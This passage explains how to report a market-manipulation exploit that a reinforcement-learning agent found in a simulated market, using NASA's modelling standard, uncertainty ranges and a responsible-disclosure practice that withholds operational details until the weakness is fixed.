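NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is the most useful guide to reporting. It lists five things that decision makers need, but leaves each project to decide what level of quality is good enough. Applied to the manipulation cycle with the illustrative numbers above, a short report could look like this:

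| NASA's item | Entry for the manipulation cycle |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | Unresolved, with an 11% chance that it would work in a real market |
| Uncertainty | About 6% to 23%, depending on how much weight the price rule and the resemblance deserve |
| Quality of the simulator and results | Passed: new random numbers and a different learner. In doubt: the price rule. Not reported: a search with linear impact, or victims who learn |
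| Warnings | The simulator applies a square root to each day's net demand, but the evidence for the square-root law comes from whole metaorders |
| Risks of relying on the result | A needless rule could cost $10 million, and a missed weakness $50 million |

NASA also requires a warning label, called a placard, on results from a simulator used outside the conditions in which it was tested. The label must state which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how this may affect the results. Optimizers tend to find strategies that nobody has tried, so many simulated exploits would need such a label.

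A report on an exploit should also give the conditions it needs. Zhou, Chen and Wei's main agent started with 750 million yuan, but agents with as little as 30 million yuan also made money in the simulation, so the strategy may not require a very large investor. Other conditions include how much the agent trades each day, how other traders have to react and whether the strategy needs trades that an exchange would block.

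How much detail to publish depends on the verdict. If an exploit is an artifact, publishing the code and the faulty rule helps other teams that may have made the same mistake. If it is real, the analyst should first tell the exchange and the regulator. A public report can then describe the mechanism and the conditions under which it works, but leave out the exact order sizes, the timing and the trained agent until someone has fixed the weakness.

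Before releasing an unresolved exploit, the analyst has to weigh the chance of helping a manipulator against the chance that an outsider will run the missing test. Zhou, Chen and Wei plan to release their code and trained agents when their paper is published. That seems reasonable for this exploit, because the agents learned to trade in one simplified market and would have little direct use in a real one. Anyone could also use the code to repeat the search under linear impact.
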